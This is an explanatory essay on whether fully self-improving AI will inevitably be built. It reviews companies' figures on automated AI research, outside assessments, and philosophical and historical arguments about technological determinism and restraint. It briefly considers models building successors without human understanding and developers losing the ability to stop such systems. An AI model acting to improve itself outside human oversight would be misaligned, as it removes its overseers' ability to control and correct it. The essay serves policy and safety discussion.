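# Is the development of self-improving AI inevitable once it is feasible?

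## Self-improving AI and how far it has come

Self-improving AI is AI that does the research and engineering needed to build its own more capable successors. For most of the field's history, people did all of that work. In 2026, the companies that train the most capable models hand a growing share of it to the models themselves, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish figures on how far this has gone. Some researchers expect the human share to shrink to almost nothing within a few years, while others think the trend will stall well before that. People also disagree about whether a fully self-improving system will be built simply because it can be, or whether companies and governments could hold back.

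The idea of self-improving AI is much older than the technology. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

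If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, self-improvement can slow down or level off, and Good gave no reason to rule that out. He also showed only what an ultraintelligent machine could do, not that anyone will build one or let it work on its own design, though he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. Current versions of the argument start from a weaker premise, which is that the machine has to be good at AI research rather than better than everyone at everything.

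### From writing code to building a successor

AI research is a repeating cycle of different jobs. Someone has an idea, such as a new network design or a better source of training data. Someone writes the code to try it, runs a small experiment on specialised chips, and usually finds a bug or gets a disappointing result. Promising ideas go into a large training run, which people monitor for crashes and odd behaviour. Researchers then evaluate the finished model by testing what it can do and how safely it behaves, and the results help them decide what to try next.

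Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI research. In coding, an engineer describes a change, the AI system writes it, and the engineer reviews the result. In experiments, the system gets a goal and a measure of success, then rewrites, runs and times the program until the measure improves. During training runs, it monitors the logs, diagnoses failures and restarts the job. To automate evaluation, the system would have to design tests that distinguish good models from bad ones and judge which results to believe. To automate ideas, it would have to decide which questions are worth the computing power. An AI system can practise coding endlessly because code either passes its tests or fails them, whereas a research direction may take a year to show its value. Much of the disagreement about self-improving AI stems from this difference.

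Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build more capable models, which in turn help build the next. It ranges from a model writing routine code for engineers who decide everything else to full RSI, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Writers differ on what the term means without the word "full". Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds "full" when he calls for legal speed limits to prevent that extreme. Because definitions differ, one person can say that RSI has begun and another that it is years off, and both can be right.

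### What the companies have measured

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It measures only the writing of code, which is one part of an engineer's job. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which the company also thought somewhat high.

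OpenAI uses a more relevant measure, the share of research tasks its agents complete. Agents are models that work through a job on their own, running programs as they go. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users. These figures cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. They exclude work that nobody gives to an agent, such as deciding what the laboratory should work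 on next year, so completing 46% of delegated tasks amounts to much less than doing 46% of research.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters when comparing this with the November figure, which sounds less advanced. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August, which measures how long the agents ran,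 not what they achieved. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

AI models are already very strong when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and real training speeds up far less. In another trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing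 cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

There is less evidence on research judgement. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This sample favoured the models because it included only moments when the human had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is progress on one test, but the 20% figure is a better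 guide to whether Claude could replace a researcher who is already making good decisions.

### Checks from outside

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. On software tasks, the horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. According to Anthropic, the doubling time has fallen from seven months to roughly four.

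*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest round of tests, including some that are harder to score. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

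AI can speed research up a great deal without taking it over. METR spent months inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, assessing how much the company's AI research had accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusions that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The public cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and adds that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

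A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it implies a far larger change in how fast researchers work. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Her argument runs as follows:

- A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose computing power grows as before. If better methods used to supply between half and two thirds of all progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for 2 to 3.
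- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery goes with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it with no extra chips therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That brings Cotra to a rough figure of tenfold today.

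Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits. But such self-reports have been too high before, and nobody has measured whether the square-root assumption holds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small controlled pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script with one of two Claude models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain between the two models on a task with a clear score.

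### Reasons to doubt that it will go all the way

Full RSI is feasible if at least one existing company could reach it with known methods and resources it can obtain. No one has shown that any company could.

Limited hardware and the time experiments take may slow self-improvement. An AI system can write an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still occupies hardware for as long as it runs. OpenAI calls computing power a limiting factor that may matter more as other obstacles are removed, and notes that its own rise in experiments coincided with a large rise in available computing. Anthropic also lists chip fabrication and electricity grids as constraints. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the remaining 10% took as long as ever, the whole would go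 only ten times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much of it. METR, however, saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Another possible obstacle is judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, and that research taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. That could be right, but it is an extrapolation. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts a forecasting model to examine what happens if AI systems are slow to learn to judge whether a good test score reflects real value. If that skill improves as quickly as the more checkable kind of research taste, the model predicts that AI will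 outdo top human experts in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. Neither date is very reliable, but the twenty-month gap shows how much the forecast depends on a rate of improvement that nobody can yet measure well.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has a more basic objection. He has argued for years that systems which learn by predicting text have no adequate model of the physical world, cannot plan properly and will not reach human-level intelligence however large they grow. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a different design. The news site The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers regard the language-model approach as a dead end, and Anthropic concedes that getting past a plateau might take a new architecture. Still, AI research happens mostly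 in text and code, so a system could be very bad at physical tasks such as cooking and very good at improving training software. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against human-level intelligence in general than against automated AI research.

Anthropic's June essay was also criticized for leaving too much open, and Scientific American said it gave few specifics about the global mechanism it suggested for slowing development. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, responding to a chart Anthropic published of how far it has automated its own work, disputed the inference that automation leads to explosive progress. He argues that delegating a task, automating it and automating a whole process are different things, and that none of them guarantees faster progress. He points to software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, they ship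 only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects people to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. METR's doubling is the best reply to the claim that delegation may not speed anything up, at least for one company over one year, but it doesn't address his prediction about the work people will keep.

Opinion has moved towards expecting faster progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes such a shift in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence most of a decade away, but by November he thought AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years off at most, and possibly months. He may be wrong, and OpenAI may be wrong about March 2028. But the doubts about chips and judgement mostly concern when full RSI arrives and how fast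 it goes, and even if LeCun's doubts are correct, another kind of system might still get there later. If the doubters are wrong, some company will one day be able to develop AI without people, and it will matter a great deal whether that company, its rivals and their governments still have a choice about doing so.

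## What the claim of inevitability says

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". By September he was asking companies and governments to slow it down. The commentator Dave Karpf responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. These positions are compatible, since Amodei may think that the technology is bound to arrive but that its timing is not settled, while Karpf is mostly concerned with the form it takes and who profits.

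### Several claims in one word

The claim that someone will build self-improving AI is much weaker than the claim that everyone will, since it is true even if only one company in fifty builds it. The stronger claim could be false because the leader pulls too far ahead or because most companies would rather rent a rival's system.

The claim that something will happen soon also needs different evidence from the claim that it will happen eventually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, points out that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. We may not know where a traveller will be after one hour but still be confident that she will have arrived after five. Similarly, someone could be confident that full RSI will come while having no idea whether it will be in 2028 or 2060. That confidence would do little to help a government decide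 what to do next year.

People can also develop a technology without using it widely. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the ethicist Nir Eisikovits argues that societies can change course even when a technology seems to be a fact of life. He gives the example of smartphones, which many American school districts banned after evidence emerged of harm to teenagers' mental health. But these bans restricted the use of a technology that already existed. Development and use are harder to separate for self-improving AI, because its first user is its developer. A company could run such a system on its own research, in its own data centres, without any customers, and limits on the public's use of AI would not apply to it.

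The most important ambiguity in the claim is whether it depends on what people do. If self-improving AI will arrive whatever anyone does, no policy can prevent it. But if it will arrive unless the main developers coordinate, that is a reason to coordinate. It is easy to start with the conditional claim and end up asserting the unconditional one, which is far harder to defend.

"It can be built" is also ambiguous. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Human researchers are physical systems and they improve AI, so it would be surprising if physics ruled out a machine that did the same. Something is technically feasible if somebody also knows a method that would work, and affordable if somebody can pay for the chips, electricity and staff. A city on the Moon is physically possible, and engineers could perhaps work out how to build one, but nobody can pay for it. Self-improving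 AI is feasible in the full sense only when at least one actor knows a method and can pay to use it. The number of such actors also matters, because a government can supervise one company much more easily than a thousand.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of the idea that whatever can be built will be built. The conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". "Possible" here means consistent with physical law and the materials available.

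The reasoning is that neglecting a technology doesn't stop progress around it. Suppose governments persuaded every company to give up automated AI research. Chips would still get cheaper, and other fields would still produce better software and better theories of learning. Eventually the neglected project might become easy enough to finish with a tiny effort, or somebody might reach the same capability by an indirect route.

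Bostrom doesn't insist that the conjecture is strictly true. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even unlimited effort would never reach it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent, successful ban on self-improving AI would be an example, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming much of what they need to prove.

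The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular ways of getting them. If the capability that matters is curing most diseases, or even AI that outperforms every human expert, slower research led by people might achieve it. The conjecture could then be true even if nobody ever lets models build their successors without human involvement.

Bostrom thinks it would be very hard to give up technological development for good, so that humanity never moves radically beyond its present state. Enough people would have to want this, no country or underground movement could remain able to continue development, and the policy would have to last for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it through worldwide surveillance or mind control might itself transform the human condition. Holding back one technology for thirty years, while it still depends on huge data centres, would be much less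 demanding.

### The argument in five steps

People who call self-improving AI inevitable don't always set out their reasons in order, but the usual case goes like this:

1. Self-improving AI is feasible.
2. Whoever builds it gains greatly.
3. Many actors are able to build it.
4. Nothing binds them all.
5. So someone will build it.

Tests of AI systems and companies' records of how much research they have handed over to AI are evidence about feasibility. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observes that models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes Amodei's January estimate that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. The change in coding has already happened, whereas the estimate is a forecast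 by someone whose company sells the models. Anyone who asks what will happen once self-improving AI is feasible has already granted the premise of feasibility, so the argument then depends on the other three premises.

The size of the gain is partly a question for economists and military planners, but companies act on the gain they expect. Karpf notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, was advertising a $30 trillion market. That figure is weak evidence of what AI will earn, though it does suggest what the company hopes to earn. But if developers came to believe they would probably lose control of a self-improving system, they would have much less reason to expect a profit from it.

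To estimate how many actors are able to build self-improving AI, one would count the organisations with enough chips, power and skilled staff, and measure how quickly rivals can copy a new model. If each able actor had a 10% chance of going ahead over some period, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one did so would be 27% with three actors, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. But real companies are not independent. They watch one another, use similar hardware and are often subject to the same laws, so a new rule or a frightening accident could lower all their chances together.

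Evidence on whether anything binds AI developers comes from laws, agreements, inspections and earlier attempts at restraint, some of which delayed feasible technologies for decades. In January, Quartz summarised Amodei's view as that the prize is too attractive for anyone to trust the companies in the race to slow it down. If so, voluntary restraint looks unpromising, but rules from outside might still work. Karpf wants such rules. He points out that supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it, and he expects that without a similar requirement, the AI industry would end up controlling its monitors.

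Rules need to bind only the actors who could build the system. Inspectors can manage if there are five such organisations, but probably not if cheap chips and published methods bring the work within reach of thousands. A rule that would work in the first years of feasibility might therefore be unenforceable twenty years later.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is likely rather than certain. A company that could build self-improving AI and expects to profit from it may still decide against it because its staff object or its directors are afraid. Such refusals are less likely to prevent development when there are more actors and they have more time.

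### What unlimited time does to small chances

Some people's main argument is that, given enough time, somebody must build full RSI, however small the chance in any one year. That is right if the yearly chance stays the same. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds it, given that nobody has done so yet. The chance that nobody has built it after *n* years is then 0.98 to the power of *n*. The chance that somebody has built it is about 64% after 50 years and about 87% after 100 years, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

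Now suppose the chance starts higher, at 5%, but shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year because inspections improve and restraint becomes habitual. Then there is about a 36% chance that the event never happens. In general, the event becomes certain only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit as more years are added. In this example, the sum approaches 1.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues analysed the same problem for nuclear war in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989). If the yearly chance of war falls by a constant proportion, the probability that war eventually happens stays below 1, whatever the starting point. If the yearly chance doesn't fall, that probability goes to 1. It also goes to 1 if the proportional reduction shrinks at a constant rate, so restraint can get stronger every year and still fail. For example, if the yearly chance again starts at 5%, falls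 by a twentieth in the first year, and each later proportional cut is a twentieth smaller than the one before, the chance levels off at about 1.8% a year, which makes war certain eventually.

| Yearly chance | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| 5%, shrinking by a twentieth each year | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| 5% in year 1, then 5% divided by the number of the year | 20% | 23% | 100% |
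| 1%, shrinking by a fifth each year | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Over fifty years, a constant 2% annual chance that self-improving AI is developed gives almost the same result as an annual chance that starts at 5% and shrinks, though only the constant chance makes development certain in the long run. Dividing 5% by the number of the year also leads to certainty, but it takes more than 500,000 years to reach even odds. Development can therefore be inevitable in the long run without this having any practical meaning for anyone alive.

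Forecasters have misused this kind of arithmetic before. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recalls that the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". The article objects that the chance of war in one year depends on what happened in earlier years. War was less likely in 1963, for example, because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. The figures in the table's last row come from the physicist Richard Garwin. The chance starts at 1% and falls each year to 80% of its previous level, so the total for all time is only 5%.

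The comparison with nuclear war may make restraint in AI look more likely to succeed than it is. Better chips and methods make self-improving AI easier to build each year, so a rule that doesn't get stronger will hold back less and less. The yearly chance that someone builds it falls only if restraint strengthens faster than the technology gets easier. An accident might lower that chance suddenly, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear war, and a rival's success might raise it. The main dispute is over whether restraint will strengthen or weaken, which can't be settled in advance.

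### Determinism without fatalism

Fatalism is the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix the outcome, and human decisions can be among those causes. Cicero's *On Fate* discusses an ancient argument that depends on confusing the two: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that calling the doctor may be part of how you recover.

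Technological determinism is the narrower thesis about history that technology develops along a largely fixed path and societies adapt to it. The AI start-up Mechanize has defended this view. A technological determinist doesn't have to be a fatalist, who would expect self-improving AI whatever constraints or incentives people faced. A determinist can believe that people will build it because enough of them will choose to, given their incentives. The five-step argument works this way, since its conclusion no longer follows if something binds the actors or removes the gain.

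The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that even strict determinism, on which only one future is physically possible, doesn't make everything inevitable. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, he said, and creatures in a deterministic world can avoid things, as a person does when dodging a baseball. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, objects that nobody thinks it was inevitable that the baseball would hit the person who dodged it. Someone who believes that determinism makes everything inevitable means everything that actually happens, including the dodge. Dennett can reply that when we ask what could have happened, we consider situations very similar to the real one rather than identical to it. In that sense, a golfer who just missed a short putt could have holed it. Steward thinks this reply supports only a heavily qualified version of Dennett's conclusion.

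For decisions about AI, the looser sense of "could" is good enough. A government wondering whether a law could delay self-improving AI wants to know what would happen in a world much like ours with that law in force, and the answer doesn't depend on whether physics is deterministic.

Belief in inevitability can help bring the outcome about. In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". He suggested that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By the end of that year, they and others had founded OpenAI. The belief that nobody could stop the race had helped add another strong competitor. Eisikovits also advises checking who is making such claims, since AI companies profit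 when people think the technology is unavoidable.

Altman's email also shows that a person can think AI is coming anyway and still care a great deal about who builds it. Bostrom adds that a technology's effects may depend on which technologies came before it, the laws and customs around it, individual choices and luck. A capability may also go unused.

Inevitability also leaves the date open. If the chance that somebody builds full RSI is a constant 2% a year, the chance that it has been built reaches one half after about 34 years. At 1% a year, that takes about 69 years. The chance approaches certainty in both cases, but the lower rate gives people about 35 more years to work out how to supervise such systems. Safeguards also remain a choice, and it matters a great deal whether a company can still stop its system.

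### "Somebody else would have"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, said in 2023 that he regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Tony Blair defended British arms sales in similar terms in 2002. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* rejects the excuse and argues that even moral theories that judge actions only by their consequences cannot justify it. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2017) is more cautious. He thinks that if nobody can prevent an injury, it may be an open question for a utilitarian who should cause it.

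Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Most people find this excuse hard to accept, since a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute if what matters morally is the difference an action makes.

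Glover separates the scientist's excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, even when he spreads it across many victims. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on the paper, gives pollution as a typical real case. The same would apply to an engineer who, like 999 others, brings self-improving AI forward by one day. Together they bring it forward by almost three years, and each is responsible for one day of that. The scientist's excuse is stronger than the bandits' because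 his refusal changes nothing if a perfect substitute is waiting.

Glover doesn't think it helps to give the familiar reply, "What if everyone did the same?" A full description of the scientist's choice has to include that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be the same as if they had refused. Versions of the test that ignore what other people will do can have terrible implications. They might imply that a state should disarm because it would be good if all states did, even though its armed rivals would then destroy it. AI companies object to unilateral restraint on similar grounds.

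Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses is free to do something useful that the person who takes the job instead might never have done. Refusal can also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the research without looking hypocritical. Such acts, in a line that Stafforini quotes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Sometimes each refusal makes the next more likely, in what Glover calls a spiral. But he admits that side effects don't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might do less harm by accepting.

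Others would say that this leaves out the person's own part in the wrong. Glover names this idea after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a related idea with the case of a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to kill twenty captives. The soldiers offer to spare nineteen if he shoots the other one. Williams argued only that accepting is not obviously right, because people who treat their deepest moral feelings as mere discomforts lose their integrity. Glover replies that other people may suffer when someone refuses to do wrong himself. We can admire the character of a person who can't bring himself to shoot and still think that he made the wrong decision.

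Glover's reply is persuasive when the substitute is perfect, but AI researchers and companies can rarely be sure of that. A replacement may arrive later, work more slowly or care less about safety, and any of these differences would change the outcome. The excuse also conflicts with the other common defence of building dangerous AI, that it is better for a careful company to get there first. Altman's email relied on that defence. A company can't claim both that its greater care is a reason to take part and that its taking part makes no difference. If it matters who builds the system, the company shares the responsibility for any speed it adds to the race.

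## The case for technological determinism

The excuse that somebody else would have built a technology works only if there is always somebody else who would. Technological determinists have tried to explain why there usually is. They argue that societies that want better machines will build much the same ones in much the same order, whoever works on them.

People have used "technological determinism" to mean different things, and the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three accounts of it in *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990). The normative account holds that technology dominates a society because people have let efficiency and productivity displace their ethical and political standards. The unintended-consequences account holds that technology escapes control because nobody can foresee all its effects. The nomological account holds that the laws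 of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future course for society. Bimber thought only the nomological account counted as determinism, since people could in principle recover their standards or get better at foreseeing effects.

### Technology out of control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was closest to the normative account. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean any method rationally worked out for maximum efficiency, in office work and surgery as much as in engineering. Ellul argued that once people can measure that one method beats the others, they adopt it without really choosing to, and then need further techniques to deal with the problems it causes. His argument might describe AI companies. If agents write acceptable code at a tenth of the price, a manager needs an unusual reason to keep paying people to write it. But the argument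 depends on having a single measure of efficiency. A model that builds its successor quickly, in a way that nobody understands, is better on speed and worse on safety, so somebody has to decide how much each counts.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many thinkers had feared that technology was out of control. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have, as when a space agency with a large rocket looks for missions that need one. He also compared modern societies to sleepwalkers, but suggested that people deliberately disconnect from some systems for a while to find out what those systems were doing to them. Winner and Ellul help explain how people might build self-improving AI without ever properly deciding to, but they do not show that this is inevitable.

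### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, came closer to a law of development. He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on the "one grand avenue of advance" in the conquest of nature. He limited this claim to productive technology and to societies that want it, and he admitted that he knew of no empirical studies. As evidence, he said that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time and that technology rarely leaps (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700). He also said that scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible 25 or even 50 years ahead, though he cited a list of embarrassing mistakes in such predictions.

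He then explained why there should be a sequence. A society can apply only what it knows. It must also be able to make the parts, and the industries around a new machine must be able to change with it. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful engine needs large, accurate iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to one. This explains why I. J. Good could describe a self-improving machine in 1965 when nobody could build one.

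However, the sequence shows that steam power needs ironworking, not that ironworking must lead to steam power. Heilbroner conceded that some societies hardly pursue invention and that rewards influence what others invent. He settled for "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, and thought technological determinism was a problem of a period in which markets and science had sped up technical change while public control of it was still rudimentary. He wrote that the problem would last until people had far more control over technology than they did in 1967. His view therefore gives only limited support to the claim that governments can't stop self-improving AI.

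### Inventing the same thing twice

Determinists rely most heavily on simultaneous invention. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. Ogburn explained the pattern in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923) by arguing that inventors draw on the existing stock of inventions. A bigger stock yields more new ones, so it grows like money at compound interest.

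Aluminium smelting is a good example. The metal is common in the earth's crust but binds tightly to oxygen, and its oxide melts only above 2,000°C. Until the 1880s, producers extracted aluminium with sodium, which was expensive. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found that molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, dissolves the oxide at about 1,000°C. An electric current through the liquid then separates the aluminium from the oxygen. Smelters still use this process.

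It was no great coincidence that Hall and Héroult made their discoveries at about the same time. Better generators had recently made large electric currents affordable, chemists had already tried electrolysis on other aluminium compounds, and a cheap method would clearly make money. If Hall had died in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But if nobody had developed good generators, neither man's discovery would have been much use to industry. The case shows that the invention didn't depend on one person, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the invention depended on the conditions the two men shared.

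The sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected 261 cases by 1961, went further and argued that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions needing explanation. Scientists often drop a project when they read that someone else has finished it, so many potential duplicates leave no trace. Surveys support this point. In one from the 1960s, more than 60% of academic scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But it's hard to say what would refute Merton's theory if even a discovery made once counts as a duplicate that somebody abandoned.

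Estimates of how often people independently make the same invention or discovery vary widely with the sample. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 major inventions from between 1800 and 1970 and found that 105 involved more than one independent effort, counting workable descriptions that nobody built. In 72 cases, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies of more ordinary work, which find far lower rates.

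| Sample | What counts as a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | Any independent effort, including workable descriptions | 55% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | Independent success or near-success | 38% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two or more teams on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| Academics' research projects, 1966 | Another scientist gets there first | about 2.5% |
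| US patents, 1998–2014 | Formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

The main reason for the gap is probably that important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an idea's discoverer drops it and somebody else has a 2–3% chance of finding it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He concludes that the major developments in science and technology would probably have come about anyway, while the smaller ones could easily have been different.

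Wars and political divisions provide a more direct test. After the First World War cut scientists off from their colleagues on the other side, the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had largely neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Even if there is a single avenue of advance, two groups can spend decades working on different parts of it.

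In the *Convergence* chapter of *What Technology Wants*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2010) argues that the concept behind an invention is typically inevitable but its form is not. He describes seven teams that worked on atomic energy in wartime secrecy. Six of them independently found the same formula for when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself, but their versions differed in notation and assumptions. Four teams mostly ignored the formula as theory, and only two built it into their experiments. Similarly, at least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and voltages.

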